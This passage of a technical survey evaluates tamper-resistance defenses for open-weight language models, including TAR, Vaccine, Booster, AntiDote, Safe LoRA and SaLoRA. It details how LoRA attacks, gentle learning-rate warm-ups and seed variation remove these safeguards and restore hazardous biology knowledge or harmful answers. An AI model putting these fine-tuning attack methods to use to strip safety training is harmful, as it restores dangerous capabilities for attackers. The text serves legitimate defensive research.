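The retain loss has two parts:

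$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) = L_{\text{LM}}(\theta) + \lVert h_\theta - h_{\theta_0} \rVert^2.$$

$L_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting harmless text. The second part penalizes differences between the model's activations $h$ on that text and those of $\theta_0$, the model produced by the first stage.

Computing the exact gradient of the first term would be extremely expensive, because a change to $\theta$ also changes every step of the attack that follows. If the attack were a single step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the chain rule would give

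$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{TR}} = (I - \eta H)\,\nabla_{\theta'} L_{\text{TR}},$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the attacker's loss. For an 8-billion-parameter model, $H$ has 8 billion rows and columns, and a 64-step attack would involve 64 such matrices. TAR replaces the whole factor with $I$. It computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it directly to the original ones, as if the attack always moved the weights by the same fixed amount. This is the first-order approximation. It makes the method affordable, but it ignores how the attack would respond to the new starting point.

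The table shows the results in percent. Retained accuracy is the score on MMLU without the subjects closest to the hazardous one.

| WMDP subject | Undefended | TAR, before attacks | TAR, average after attacks | Retained accuracy, undefended | Retained accuracy, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

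These averages are far better than those of earlier methods such as RMU, which averaged 64.9 percent in biology after the same attacks. But TAR lowers the model's general knowledge score by 7.5 to 12.6 points before any attack.

### Which update types the tests included

The simulated attacks used different data and learning rates, but all of them used full-parameter fine-tuning. Most of the test attacks did too.

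| Version of TAR | Simulated, full | Simulated, LoRA | Tests, full | Tests, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 6 | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| Chemistry | 6 | 0 | 22 | 2 |
| Cybersecurity | 6 | 0 | 22 | 2 |
| Refusal | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The refusal version is meant to keep a model refusing harmful requests after an attack. It uses a different tamper-resistance loss, which rewards the attacked model for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer. Its benefit was small even against full fine-tuning. After the five attacks, the average attack success rate was 63.9 percent, compared with 72.5 percent for the ordinary Llama 3. Before any attack, the TAR version was less safe than the ordinary model, with a success rate of 31.4 percent against 14.7. Its conversation quality score also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. None of the five attacks used LoRA, so the tests don't show how well the refusal version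 would resist it.

The knowledge versions were tested against LoRA, and the results for individual attacks are quite different from the averages. The figures below are WMDP accuracies in percent after 500 steps, each the mean of three runs.

| Attack on the TAR model | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, two attacks | 68 and 62 | 38 and 32 | 36 and 34 |
| Full, learning rate below the simulated range | 60 and 61 | 27 and 30 | 25 and 26 |
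| Full, learning rate that repeatedly falls and resets | 53 and 52 | 25 and 25 | 33 and 36 |
| Full, all other attacks | 24 to 44 | 23 to 38 | 24 to 32 |

In biology, the better LoRA attack brought accuracy to within three points of the undefended model's, restoring about 95 percent of the above-chance accuracy that TAR had removed. In the other two subjects, the same attack restored a little over half of that accuracy and did about as well as the strongest full-parameter attack. LoRA therefore clearly broke the biology version and damaged the other two.

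Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR is not reliably robust to parameter-efficient attacks. The table shows that in biology, LoRA attacks worked, but so did full fine-tuning when the learning rate was lower than any in the simulated attacks or followed a schedule they had not included. TAR seems to protect against attacks similar to those it was trained on, and changing the update type is one of several ways to get around it.

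The LoRA attacks used the same learning rates as the full-parameter ones, so they were probably not tuned for LoRA, which usually works best at a higher rate. Hossain and colleagues later attacked TAR with settings chosen separately for each update type.

LoRA's success also shows that a rank-16 change per matrix is enough to restore most of the TAR model's biology knowledge. Full fine-tuning could in principle make the same change. TAR made one common way of searching for unsafe weights fail, but such weights still exist close to the released model.

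### How an average hides a successful attack

For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues emphasize the average accuracy across attacks, which is 35.2 percent, about ten points above guessing. But an attacker can try several attacks and keep the best result, so the average understates what an attacker can achieve.

A made-up example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a defense holds 24 of 26 attacks at 25 percent, exactly the level of guessing, while two LoRA attacks restore the full 70 percent. The average is

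$$\frac{24 \times 25 + 2 \times 70}{26} \approx 28.5.$$

An attacker who chooses LoRA can completely undo the defense, but a reader who sees only the 28.5 percent average would conclude that it works almost perfectly. Adding 24 more variants of the failed attacks to the evaluation would improve the average to 26.8 percent without any change to the model.

The real figures show a similar pattern. Leaving out the two LoRA attacks, the most successful in the set, would lower the biology average by only about 2.5 points. The other successful attacks contribute more to the total, but 18 of the 26 attacks ended at 30 percent or less, and these largely determine the average.

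In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) criticized the evaluation in TAR's first release. Twenty of its 28 biology attacks used the same training dataset and differed only in settings such as the learning rate, batch size or update type, so an average over all 28 mostly reflects how many variants of each attack the evaluators included. They argue that a security claim should rest on the worst case, which for TAR meant the two LoRA attacks.

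The average still has some use. It measures how often an attacker who picks settings at random from this list would succeed, though not one who has read the paper and knows which settings work. It also shows that TAR has a real effect on fine-tuning, while RMU has very little.

### The re-evaluation of December 2024

Qi and colleagues reran several of the original attacks on the public TAR biology model. Two of the attacks differ only in update type and use the same hazardous text, learning rate, batch size and number of steps. In the original tests, full fine-tuning had restored accuracy to about 45 percent, while LoRA had largely broken the safeguard. The new runs confirmed the LoRA result.

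Qi and colleagues also showed that full fine-tuning could do much better than the original paper suggested. They ran each of three full-parameter attacks five times, changing only the random seed that sets the order of the training examples. Two of these attacks had failed completely in the original tests, but the best of the five runs exceeded 60 percent for all three. The original scores fell within the range of the new ones, so the first tests were consistent with the new ones but showed only one draw from a wide distribution.

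A bug explained part of this. Tamirisa and colleagues found that the data-loading software they used had overridden their random seeds, so the test attacks presented their examples in orders that the simulated attacks had already used during training. They fixed the bug and now report results for 500-step attacks, averaged over three seeds. The first version of the paper used 1,000 steps by default and claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000. According to Tamirisa and colleagues, the attacker's loss stays high for the first 500 steps regardless of the order of the examples, and becomes unpredictable after that.

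The difference between 500 and 1,000 steps matters little to an attacker. Qi and colleagues estimate that a 1,000-step attack takes about $8.9 \times 10^{17}$ arithmetic operations with full-parameter fine-tuning and about $7.1 \times 10^{17}$ with LoRA. An A100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed would finish the full-parameter attack in roughly two hours, at a cost of a few dollars in GPU time, and the last 500 steps would account for perhaps half of that. LoRA reduces the computation by only about a fifth, since it mainly saves memory.

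In the MIT master's thesis *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Zhang (2025) tested TAR against both full-parameter and parameter-efficient fine-tuning and also found it unpredictable. TAR made models more resistant than models without safeguards, but the same attack could succeed from one initialization and fail from another. LoRA adds a source of randomness because it draws the matrix $A$ at random, whereas full fine-tuning always starts from the released weights and varies only in data order and similar details.

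An unreliable attack is still a serious threat when the attacker can repeat it. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $n$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $1 - (1-p)^n$. An attack that works one time in five has a 67 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, and an 89 percent chance in ten. Zhang likewise treats a single success as a critical failure, since an attacker needs only one working copy.

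In one full-parameter attack from the re-evaluation, Qi and colleagues trained the model only on the harmless text that TAR is supposed to leave alone. This also restored much of the accuracy on hazardous biology, although the data should not have contained that knowledge. They conclude that TAR had hidden the knowledge instead of deleting it. If so, that would help explain why a rank-16 adapter was enough, since it only had to restore access to facts still in the frozen weights, rather than store thousands of facts about biology itself.

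Harmless training does not always have this effect, and the outcome again depended on how the training was set up. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned the biology model on economics texts, its accuracy on economics questions rose by five points, while its WMDP score rose only from 28.1 to 30.1 percent. Their own attacks that used harmless text also left the model close to guessing.

Qi and colleagues found the same weakness in RepNoise, a defense by Rosati and colleagues that pushes Llama 2's activations on harmful requests toward random noise. The original tests had always presented the training data in the same order. At two of the three learning rates, the best of five attempts with shuffled data made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one. Training the defended model on 100 harmless examples also brought back many of its harmful answers. These runs did not compare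 full-parameter and parameter-efficient fine-tuning.

Safes are rated by a more modest standard. As Qi and colleagues point out, a TL-15 rating means that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A developer could make a similar claim about a model, such as that it resists full fine-tuning for a stated number of steps. But any list of common tools for attacking an open-weight model should include LoRA.

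### What TAR does to the model before any attack

The usefulness of TAR's resistance depends partly on its side effects. Tamirisa and colleagues measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Qi and colleagues added tests in which the model writes out its answers. Scores are in percent.

| Test | Llama 3 8B | With TAR |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4 | 4.8 |
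| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 56.1 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7 | 21.1 |
| Harmful requests fully answered | 4.3 | 18.8 |

The damage is much worse on the written tests because the model often produces strings of unrelated word fragments, even for basic questions such as "What is microbiology?" The last row, which uses the same 330 harmful requests as the 2023 comparison, suggests that TAR weakened the model's ordinary refusal training.

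The harmless training data for an earlier version of the biology model contained a good deal of the text that the model was supposed to unlearn. When Qi and colleagues put the WMDP questions in Llama 3's normal chat format and read the full answers, that version scored above 45 percent without any fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues then cleaned the data and trained a new model. The new model no longer did this, but it was much more likely to produce nonsense on harmless biology questions. The table shows the corrected model's scores.

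A developer might accept such losses for a permanent safeguard. They are harder to justify when an inexpensive LoRA run can remove the safeguard, because ordinary users lose the abilities and attackers are the people most willing to work to get around the defense.

### Why most full-parameter attacks fail

Qi and colleagues plotted full-parameter attacks step by step to find the cause of TAR's resistance. In the less successful runs, the gradients were extremely large during the first few steps and the loss spiked. They suspect that these gradients change the weights too much, which wrecks the model before it can relearn anything. They then made the learning rate rise more slowly at the beginning and decline later. The spike mostly disappeared, the loss fell smoothly toward zero, and the attack largely recovered the biology score every time, with no noticeable increase in computation.

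Two of the original results fit this explanation. Tamirisa and colleagues report that whenever an attack failed to recover the hazardous knowledge, the attacked model's general accuracy was also low. The failed attacks had thus damaged the whole model. The team also trained a model without Random Mapping, going straight to the simulated attacks. The test attacks were designed to raise this model's score on hazardous biology, but they lowered it from 47.3 percent to an average of 35.5 percent.

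The collapse counts in TAR's favor, because a successful attack has to leave the model useful. But it is only valuable if attackers cannot easily avoid it, and starting the fine-tuning more gently avoided it.

Large gradients are probably only part of the explanation, because most of these attacks used a version of Adam, whose first step is about the same length whether the gradient is large or small. The step's direction must then matter too. TAR trains the weights so that ordinary steps along the attacker's gradient lead into a region where the model outputs noise.

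A brief explosion could also have a lasting effect through Adam's running estimate of gradient size. With the usual settings, a very large gradient inflates this estimate for roughly a thousand steps, which makes later updates smaller. The explosion could move the model into a high-loss region and leave later updates too small to get it out. This would match a run by Tamirisa and colleagues in which the attacker's loss stopped falling after 200 steps and stayed above 7 nats for all 1,000. Neither team tested this conjecture.

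### Does LoRA's zero start avoid the explosion?

LoRA begins with $B = 0$, so its first step is computed from the same gradient $G$ as the first full-parameter step. The gradient with respect to $B$ is $sGA^\top$. If $G$ is enormous, this gradient will normally be very large too, so starting at $B = 0$ does not ensure a gentler start than full fine-tuning.

LoRA does take a much shorter first step. With Adam and a learning rate of $\eta$, full fine-tuning moves every entry of a weight matrix by about $\eta$, so each row of the matrix, which has $n$ entries, moves a distance of $\eta\sqrt{n}$. LoRA moves the entries of $B$ by $\eta$, and this reaches the weight matrix only through $A$. With the usual initialization, each of $A$'s $r$ rows has a squared length of about 1/3, and the rows are nearly perpendicular. Each row of the weight matrix therefore moves about $\eta s\sqrt{r/3}$. The ratio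 of the two distances is

$$\frac{\eta s\sqrt{r/3}}{\eta\sqrt{n}} = s\sqrt{\frac{r}{3n}}.$$

Tamirisa and colleagues used a rank of 16 and a scale $s$ of 2. For a Llama 3 8B matrix with 4,096 inputs, the ratio is 0.07, so at the same learning rate, LoRA's first step was about 14 times shorter than that of full fine-tuning. For the matrices with 14,336 inputs, it was about 26 times shorter.

A shorter step can help if the gradients explode only after a first step of normal length, because LoRA may never reach the weights where that happens. It would not help if the gradients are already enormous at the released weights, where both methods start. The first case is more plausible because a slower start worked in Qi and colleagues' full-parameter runs, even though it leaves the released weights, and therefore the first gradient, unchanged.

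The individual biology results also support this version of the hypothesis. The full-parameter attacks with a learning rate one-tenth of the smallest simulated one took first steps about as long as LoRA's and recovered 60 and 61 percent. In the same tests, attacks with a short warm-up at the normal learning rates ended at only 25 percent. Small early steps thus seem able to defeat the biology version with either full-parameter or LoRA updates, if the steps stay small for long enough.

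The length of the steps explains the results in chemistry and cybersecurity less well. In these subjects, the full-parameter attacks at the low learning rate stayed between 25 and 30 percent, while LoRA reached 32 to 38 percent. The direction of LoRA's updates may also have helped it. Its early updates can only use the few input directions that $A$ happens to contain, and TAR never trained the model to resist updates of that kind. Alternatively, the full-parameter attacks at the low learning rate may have needed more than 500 steps.

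The gradient plots that Qi and colleagues discuss all come from full-parameter runs, so it remains a hypothesis that LoRA avoids the explosion. A fairly simple experiment could test this by making LoRA's early steps as long as those of full fine-tuning. If LoRA then failed against TAR, step length would be the likely reason for its usual success. If it still succeeded, the low-rank form of the update would be the better explanation.

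If step length is the cause, a defense needs to resist slow attacks by both full fine-tuning and LoRA, but its developer may not need to simulate LoRA specifically. If direction is the cause, a defense trained against full fine-tuning could remain open to LoRA no matter how many learning rates the developer simulates.

### Adding the successful attack to the training

Tamirisa and colleagues suggest that future work could easily fix TAR's weakness against parameter-efficient attacks by adding those attacks to the simulations used in training. They showed that this approach worked against a two-phase attack that trains on both harmless and hazardous text and had broken earlier versions of TAR. The table shows biology accuracy in percent after the attacks, for TAR trained with and without a 64-step version of the two-phase attack.

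| Simulated attacks | Two-phase attack | Average of all 26 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Without the two-phase attack | 58.7 | 44.9 |
| With the two-phase attack | 29.7 | 35.2 |

The patch worked well against the two-phase attack it targeted, even though the test attacks were about eight times as long as the simulated one. It also helped against other attacks. The two-phase attack makes up only two of the 26 tests, so the drop in its scores explains about 2.2 of the 9.7 points by which the average fell. Scores on the other 24 tests must have fallen by about eight points on average.

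But the two-phase attack is full-parameter, and so were the simulations that the patch added. Tamirisa and colleagues report no version of TAR trained against LoRA. The final biology model includes the two-phase patch, and LoRA still reached 68 percent on it, so any resistance to full-parameter attacks that the model gained from the patch did not carry over to LoRA well enough to protect it.

TAR's objective also allows training against LoRA attacks. The developer could simulate a LoRA attack, merge the adapter to obtain $\theta'$, and compute the gradient there as before. The first-order approximation treats any attack as a displacement of the weights, however the attacker produced it. Simulating LoRA would also need less memory than simulating full fine-tuning, although the update to the defended model would still involve all its weights.

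Choosing which LoRA attacks to simulate is harder. They vary in rank, adapted layers, scale and learning rate, and every run starts from a new random $A$. A defense that resists rank 16 on all layers might fail against rank 64, or against an adapter on the attention matrices alone. With full fine-tuning, simulating six variants still left the biology version open to a lower learning rate and a different schedule. An attacker can also wait until the developer publishes the patched model, then look for a setting the developer left out.

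Increasing resistance may also further reduce general ability. When Tamirisa and colleagues raised the weight of the tamper-resistance loss from 1 to 4, average biology accuracy after the attacks fell from 39.9 to 35.2 percent, but retained accuracy before any attack also fell, from 62.5 to 54.7 percent. The patched model would have to resist LoRA without losing much more general ability, because it already fails at most school mathematics problems.

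## Vaccine, Booster and other defenses developed against LoRA attacks

TAR's developers trained it to resist full fine-tuning, but LoRA attacks defeated it. Several other defenses, by contrast, were built and tested mainly with LoRA, and were tested with full fine-tuning later or not at all. Most of this work addresses commercial fine-tuning services, where a company trains its own model on examples that a customer uploads. The attacker is a customer who hides harmful examples in the upload.

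A customer who fine-tunes a model through a company's service controls only the data. The company picks the update type, the learning rate and the number of steps, and it can also inspect the upload. In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) tested mostly small shares of harmful data, arguing that ordinary screening would catch larger ones. They used LoRA partly because they were short of computing power. Someone who downloads the weights has none of the customer's limits, so a defense that works for a service has only been shown to stop a much weaker attacker.

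Huang and colleagues' 2024 survey sorts defenses into the same three stages as Hossain and colleagues. *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) lists 33 defenses by stage. Only seven, including Vaccine, are alignment-stage defenses, the kind that could protect open weights. Booster is also an alignment-stage defense.

### Vaccine: safe answers under a push

Huang, Hu and Liu fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama 2 7B on data with a growing share of harmful examples. The more harmful data they used, the further the outputs of the attention layers drifted from their original values, even on the requests used for safety training. They suspect that this drift is what breaks the safeguard. Vaccine therefore trains the model to give safe answers while an artificial push shifts those outputs:

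$$\min_w \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho} f_\epsilon(w).$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights in training, and $f_\epsilon(w)$ is the loss on safe answers to harmful requests when the program adds a shift $\epsilon_l$ to the output of each layer $l$. The combined length of the shifts cannot exceed $\rho$. To first order, the most damaging shift follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer outputs $e_l$:

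$$\epsilon_l = \rho\,\frac{\nabla_{e_l} f}{\lVert \nabla_{e} f\rVert}.$$

The denominator covers all layers together. Each training step needs two passes, one to find the shift and one to train with it, so training takes twice as long. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) shifts only selected layers to save memory. The direction of the shift matters. With random shifts of one size, 56.0 percent of the model's answers were unsafe after an attack and it was 73.8 percent accurate on the customer's task, compared with 49.0 percent and 93.6 percent with gradient-based shifts.

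Vaccine's objective does not depend on rank, so in principle it covers any weight change that moves the layer outputs no further than the training did. But Huang, Hu and Liu trained the safeguard as a rank-8 adapter on the attention matrices, merged it, and then attacked with a second rank-8 adapter. Because the safeguard is itself a rank-8 change, a second adapter of that rank could cancel it, as with LoX.

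The table shows harmful scores, the percentage of answers to new harmful requests that a classifier marks as unsafe. In each test, the team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 1,000 examples, most of them movie reviews to classify as positive or negative.

| Share of harmful examples | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine's tests (rank 8): ordinary safety training | 48.6 | 52.6 | 55.2 | 60.0 |
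| Vaccine's tests: Vaccine | 42.4 | 42.8 | 48.2 | 56.6 |
| Booster's tests (rank 32): ordinary safety training | 1.3 | 21.9 | 33.7 | 61.7 |
| Booster's tests: Vaccine | 1.3 | 12.1 | 28.3 | 55.2 |
| Booster's tests: Booster | 1.9 | 4.8 | 8.3 | 25.5 |

In its original tests, Vaccine lowered the score by 7 points at 10 percent harmful data and by about 3 at 20 percent. The underlying safety training was weak, since nearly half the answers were unsafe even when the customer's data contained nothing harmful. The Booster tests used an enriched set of safety data, which probably explains their much lower starting score. The two papers' scores are therefore not comparable, but in both, Vaccine's benefit was modest and all the main attacks used LoRA.

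### Booster: making harmful training slow

Booster also uses harmful answers while building the defense. Let $f(w)$ be the loss on safe answers and $h(w)$ the loss on harmful ones, which an attacker's training tries to lower. Booster minimizes

$$f(w) + \lambda\left(h(w) - h\!\left(w - \alpha\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert}\right)\right).$$

The expression in large brackets is how much the harmful loss would fall if the attacker took one step of length $\alpha$ in the direction of steepest descent. For small $\alpha$ it is roughly $\alpha\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert$, so Booster favors weights where the harmful loss is nearly flat. An attacker who starts from such weights should make slow progress.

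Booster drops the second derivatives from the exact gradient, as TAR does. Each update then needs three gradients, and training takes about three times as long as ordinary safety training. Huang and colleagues had first tried to push the harmful loss up directly, but the model then repeated a single word whatever the prompt. After safety training, the harmful loss was 1.7 for the Booster model and 3.9 for the ordinary model, so the Booster model initially assigns harmful answers a higher probability. Booster protects the model by making this loss fall more slowly during harmful fine-tuning.

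When 10 percent of the fine-tuning data was harmful, Booster cut the harmful score from 33.7 to 8.3 percent, a far larger effect than Vaccine's. But the protection weakens as training goes on. At the same harmful share, raising the number of examples from 500 to 2,500 raised Booster's score from 3.8 to 50.9 percent and the ordinary model's from 13.6 to 75.3 percent. The larger dataset contains 250 harmful examples, which would take little effort for an attacker with their own GPU. In another test, on general instructions, training for 100 passes through the data instead of 20 left Booster at 36.7 percent and the ordinary model at 40.7 percent. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines the general problem of how defenses against malicious fine-tuning erode under continued training.

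The LoRA attack itself was also mild. Its learning rate was 50 times lower than the one the team used to train the safeguard, and its scale $s$ was only 1/8. By the formula used above for TAR, the first step of such an attack is shorter than a full-parameter step at the same learning rate by a factor of

$$s\sqrt{\frac{r}{3n}} = \frac{1}{8}\sqrt{\frac{32}{3\times 4{,}096}} \approx 0.006,$$

or roughly 1 to 157. For the LoRA attacks on TAR, the ratio was about 1 to 14. A company has good reason to fine-tune gently, since it wants the customer's model to work. An attacker with the weights can raise the learning rate until the safeguard gives way or the model breaks, and Hossain and colleagues later tested Booster and Targeted Vaccine with attacks tuned in this way.

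### The same defenses against full fine-tuning

Booster's tests include no full-parameter attack. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* tests both Vaccine and Booster against one, and argues that most earlier alignment-stage defenses were aimed at parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Its standard attack closely resembles one of the LoRA attacks in the Booster paper. Both attacks train for 2,000 steps at the same learning rate on 200 harmful examples and 800 school mathematics problems, and both take their harmful examples and test requests from the public BeaverTails collection.

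| Defense | LoRA attack on Llama 2 7B | Full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 40.0 | 38.8 |
| Vaccine | 24.6 | 48.5 |
| Booster | 17.3 | 43.4 |

LoRA and full fine-tuning were about equally effective against ordinary safety training. Vaccine and Booster both helped considerably against LoRA. Against full fine-tuning, Booster was no better than ordinary safety training, given that results varied by 3 to 4 points between runs, and Vaccine was worse. Results were similar with two other attack datasets and two other sets of test requests. Across the nine combinations of dataset and test set, Vaccine never beat ordinary safety training against full fine-tuning, and Booster did so in three, by at most 3 points.

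The comparison is not controlled, because the models differ in size and family, and so do the judges used to classify answers as harmful. Booster is also easy to misconfigure. In its developers' tests, making the simulated step $\alpha$ five times longer raised the harmful score from 8.3 to 72.4 percent, about twice the score with no special defense. The Qwen result could partly reflect poor settings, since a team testing a rival's method on a new model may not find the best ones.

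If the failure is real, it may be due to the rank of the update, but it may also be due to how far the weights move. At the same learning rate, full fine-tuning moves the weights much further per step than LoRA does, and Booster simulates only a single short step, so a full-parameter run may go beyond the flat region that Booster creates. The equal results against ordinary safety training don't rule this out. A defense that triples the distance the weights must move would stop a run that could only just cover the original distance, but would barely delay one that could go much further.

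The same paper offers some evidence for distance. Its own defense, Patcher, simulates full fine-tuning on harmful data for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, $\delta$. It then trains the model for 1,000 steps to answer safely both with and without that change:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}L(\theta+\delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}L(\theta),$$

where $L$ is the loss on safe answers. After 15 rounds of this, the attack in the table produced harmful answers to only 18.1 percent of requests. When the simulated attack lasted just 50 steps, the defense was not robust, though the update type was the same. The length of the simulated attack evidently matters a good deal. TAR, which simulates 64 steps, did worst of all in this comparison, at 79.6 percent.

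When the attacker used a different harmful dataset, Toxic-DPO, Patcher reduced the attack success rate on AdvBench only slightly, to 71.4 percent from 76.1 percent with ordinary safety training.

Rank could still matter for Booster if the defender trains only an adapter, as Huang and colleagues apparently did. The gradient $\nabla h$ then covers only the adapter's weights. For the matrix $B$ it is $sGA^\top$, where $G$ is the gradient with respect to the full weight matrix. Making $GA^\top$ small flattens the harmful loss along the input directions that $A$ contains. The rest of $G$ can stay as large as it was, and full fine-tuning uses all of $G$. An experiment could separate this explanation from the one about distance by training Booster once with an adapter and once with all the weights, then attacking each version with both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

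### AntiDote: a network that writes adapters

*AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2026) names full-parameter fine-tuning as a threat to open weights, but its simulated attacker produces LoRA weights. The method is unrelated to Antidote, a repair method by Huang and colleagues.

The attacker is a hypernetwork, a neural network whose output is the weights of another network. It reads the activations that the defended model produces at a given layer while processing a harmful request, and it returns two thin matrices, which the program adds to that layer as an adapter. Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the defended model stays fixed and the hypernetwork learns to maximize

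$$\log\sigma\big(\log p(y_h) - \log p(y_s)\big),$$

where $y_h$ is a harmful answer, $y_s$ a safe one, $p$ the probability the attacked model assigns to each, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In the second phase the hypernetwork stays fixed, and the defended model learns to prefer the safe answer despite the malicious adapter. A separate loss, which the program computes with the malicious adapter removed, preserves the model's general abilities. The defender's changes are low-rank too, in the form of a rank-16 adapter.

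Simulating attacks with a hypernetwork takes little compute, because it generates an adapter in one pass instead of running hundreds of training steps. The simulated attacks are stronger than real ones in one respect, since the hypernetwork can generate a new adapter for every request, while a fine-tuned model uses the same weights for all requests. But the simulation involves no fine-tuning. The defended model learns to withstand the low-rank changes that the hypernetwork has learned to generate, and a gradient-based attack, with or without LoRA, may change the weights in entirely different ways.

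In the main test, Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned ten models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters on data that was 20 percent harmful. For Llama 3.1 8B, the harmful score was 38.1 percent with ordinary safety training, 8.8 with Booster and 5.9 with AntiDote. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 44.2, 13.5 and 9.8. Booster did slightly better than AntiDote on one of the ten models. Average accuracy across four ordinary tasks was 66.4 percent with AntiDote and 66.2 percent for the ordinary model.

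Sanyal and colleagues do not specify whether these attacks used full or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, but this can be partly inferred from their hardware. They ran everything on three 48 GB A6000 cards, for a total of 144 GB. By the usual count of 16 bytes per parameter, full fine-tuning of a 27-billion-parameter model takes 432 GB before activations, while an 8-billion-parameter model would just about fit. The attacks on the larger models must therefore have been parameter-efficient, unless they moved most of the training state to ordinary memory.

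It is still unclear how well AntiDote resists full fine-tuning. The Patcher comparison discusses it among earlier defenses but leaves it out of the main tests. AntiDote's strong results in Sanyal and colleagues' tests may not carry over to full fine-tuning, since Booster also did very well in those tests but then gave no clear benefit against a known full-parameter attack.

### Safe LoRA and SaLoRA: limits on the adapter

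A company that runs the training can also restrict the update itself. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, do this after training. They subtract the weights of an unaligned model, usually the public base version, from those of the safety-trained version to get a matrix $V$ for each layer. From this they compute

$$C = \frac{VV^\top}{\lVert V\rVert_F},$$

where the denominator is the square root of the sum of all squared entries of $V$. Multiplying the customer's update $\Delta W$ by $C$ keeps mainly the parts that lie along directions in which safety training changed the weights. Safe LoRA compares $C\Delta W$ with $\Delta W$ in each layer and makes the replacement only where the two differ most, since each replacement may also cost some of what the customer wanted the model to learn.

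Hsu and colleagues attacked Llama 2-Chat 7B by training it on the 100 harmful examples from the 2023 comparison by Qi and colleagues, using either rank-8 LoRA or full fine-tuning. They then applied their defense to every layer that the attack had changed.

| Llama 2-Chat 7B | Attack success rate | MT-Bench (conversation quality, out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0% | 6.31 |
| LoRA attack | 95.8% | 4.54 |
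| LoRA attack, then Safe LoRA | 3.0% | 6.34 |
| Full fine-tuning attack | 95.5% | 4.33 |
| Full fine-tuning attack, then Safe LoRA | 3.0% | 6.40 |

The method works equally well on both update types, as expected, because it operates on the finished $\Delta W$ however the attacker produced it. The repaired models are so close to the original on both measures that applying $C$ to every layer may have erased nearly the whole update. That is the right outcome for purely harmful data but would be useless to an honest customer.

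In a fairer test, Hsu and colleagues used LoRA to train the model on a mix of 1,000 dialogue summaries and the 100 harmful examples, then applied the method to seven layers. The attack success rate fell from 45.5 to 8.8 percent, while the summary score fell only from 50.7 to 49.8 (it was 34 before training). The attack success rates are rough because they come from a search for refusal phrases.

The attack rows also show how each update type affected the model's other abilities, which the 2023 comparison did not report. Conversation quality fell by 28 percent with LoRA and by 31 percent with full fine-tuning. Both would fail a 10 percent limit like the one Hossain and colleagues apply to a different test. Hsu and colleagues used the same settings for both update types, so the small difference is weak evidence of which is better when each is properly tuned.

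Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, build the restriction into the adapter. They collect the outputs of a layer on about 300 harmful requests with safe answers and find the strongest directions in those outputs, which form the columns of a matrix $U$. During fine-tuning, every change to the layer passes through a fixed filter:

$$\Delta W = (I - UU^\top)(BA - B_0A_0).$$

$B_0$ and $A_0$ are the starting values of the two adapter matrices. SaLoRA uses the customer's data to set them because the filter makes training harder. Since the columns of $U$ are perpendicular and have length one, $U^\top\Delta W = 0$. For a given input, whatever the adapter learns, it cannot change the part of this layer's output that lies along the safety directions, though the input can still change if earlier layers have adapters. Li, Si and colleagues report that SaLoRA preserved safety better than other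 adapter methods, with comparable or better results on the customers' tasks. Their main concern is harmless data that accidentally weakens refusals.

Safe LoRA and SaLoRA suit a fine-tuning service, where the customer has no access to the training program, but they don't protect a downloaded model. Their matrices, $C$ and $I - UU^\top$, multiply only the fine-tuning update, which is zero when the model is released. The released weights are therefore the same with or without either method, and an attacker who trains with ordinary LoRA or full fine-tuning has nothing to remove or work around. A developer could publish the matrix with the weights and ask people to use it, which might help careful users avoid weakening the safeguards by accident.

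### Why robustness to one update type does not carry over

A model that stayed safe under every full update would also withstand LoRA, since every merged LoRA update is also a full update. Hsu and colleagues describe LoRA as a search within a smaller subset of the possible matrices, so withstanding LoRA does not imply that a model would withstand updates outside that subset. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the updates of rank 16 or less form a set with 130,816 dimensions, inside a space with 16.8 million. By this logic, full fine-tuning is the stricter test, and a developer could skip testing with LoRA.

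No model stays safe under every possible full-parameter update, because these updates can turn it into any other model with the same architecture, including the base version without safety training and any that someone could train from scratch. A claim of robustness is meaningful only if it specifies a limit on the attacker, such as a number of training steps or dollars.

Let $R_{\text{full}}(b)$ and $R_{\text{LoRA}}(b)$ be the sets of weights an attacker can reach with a budget $b$ by full fine-tuning and by LoRA. With such a limit, $R_{\text{LoRA}}(b)$ is no longer a subset of $R_{\text{full}}(b)$. Suppose the budget is 500 training steps and the LoRA rank is 16. A full-parameter run normally changes each matrix in far more than 16 directions, so it almost never ends at weights that differ from the original by a rank-16 matrix. Most end points of the LoRA runs are therefore missing from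 $R_{\text{full}}(b)$, and a defense could make every point in one set safe without protecting the other.

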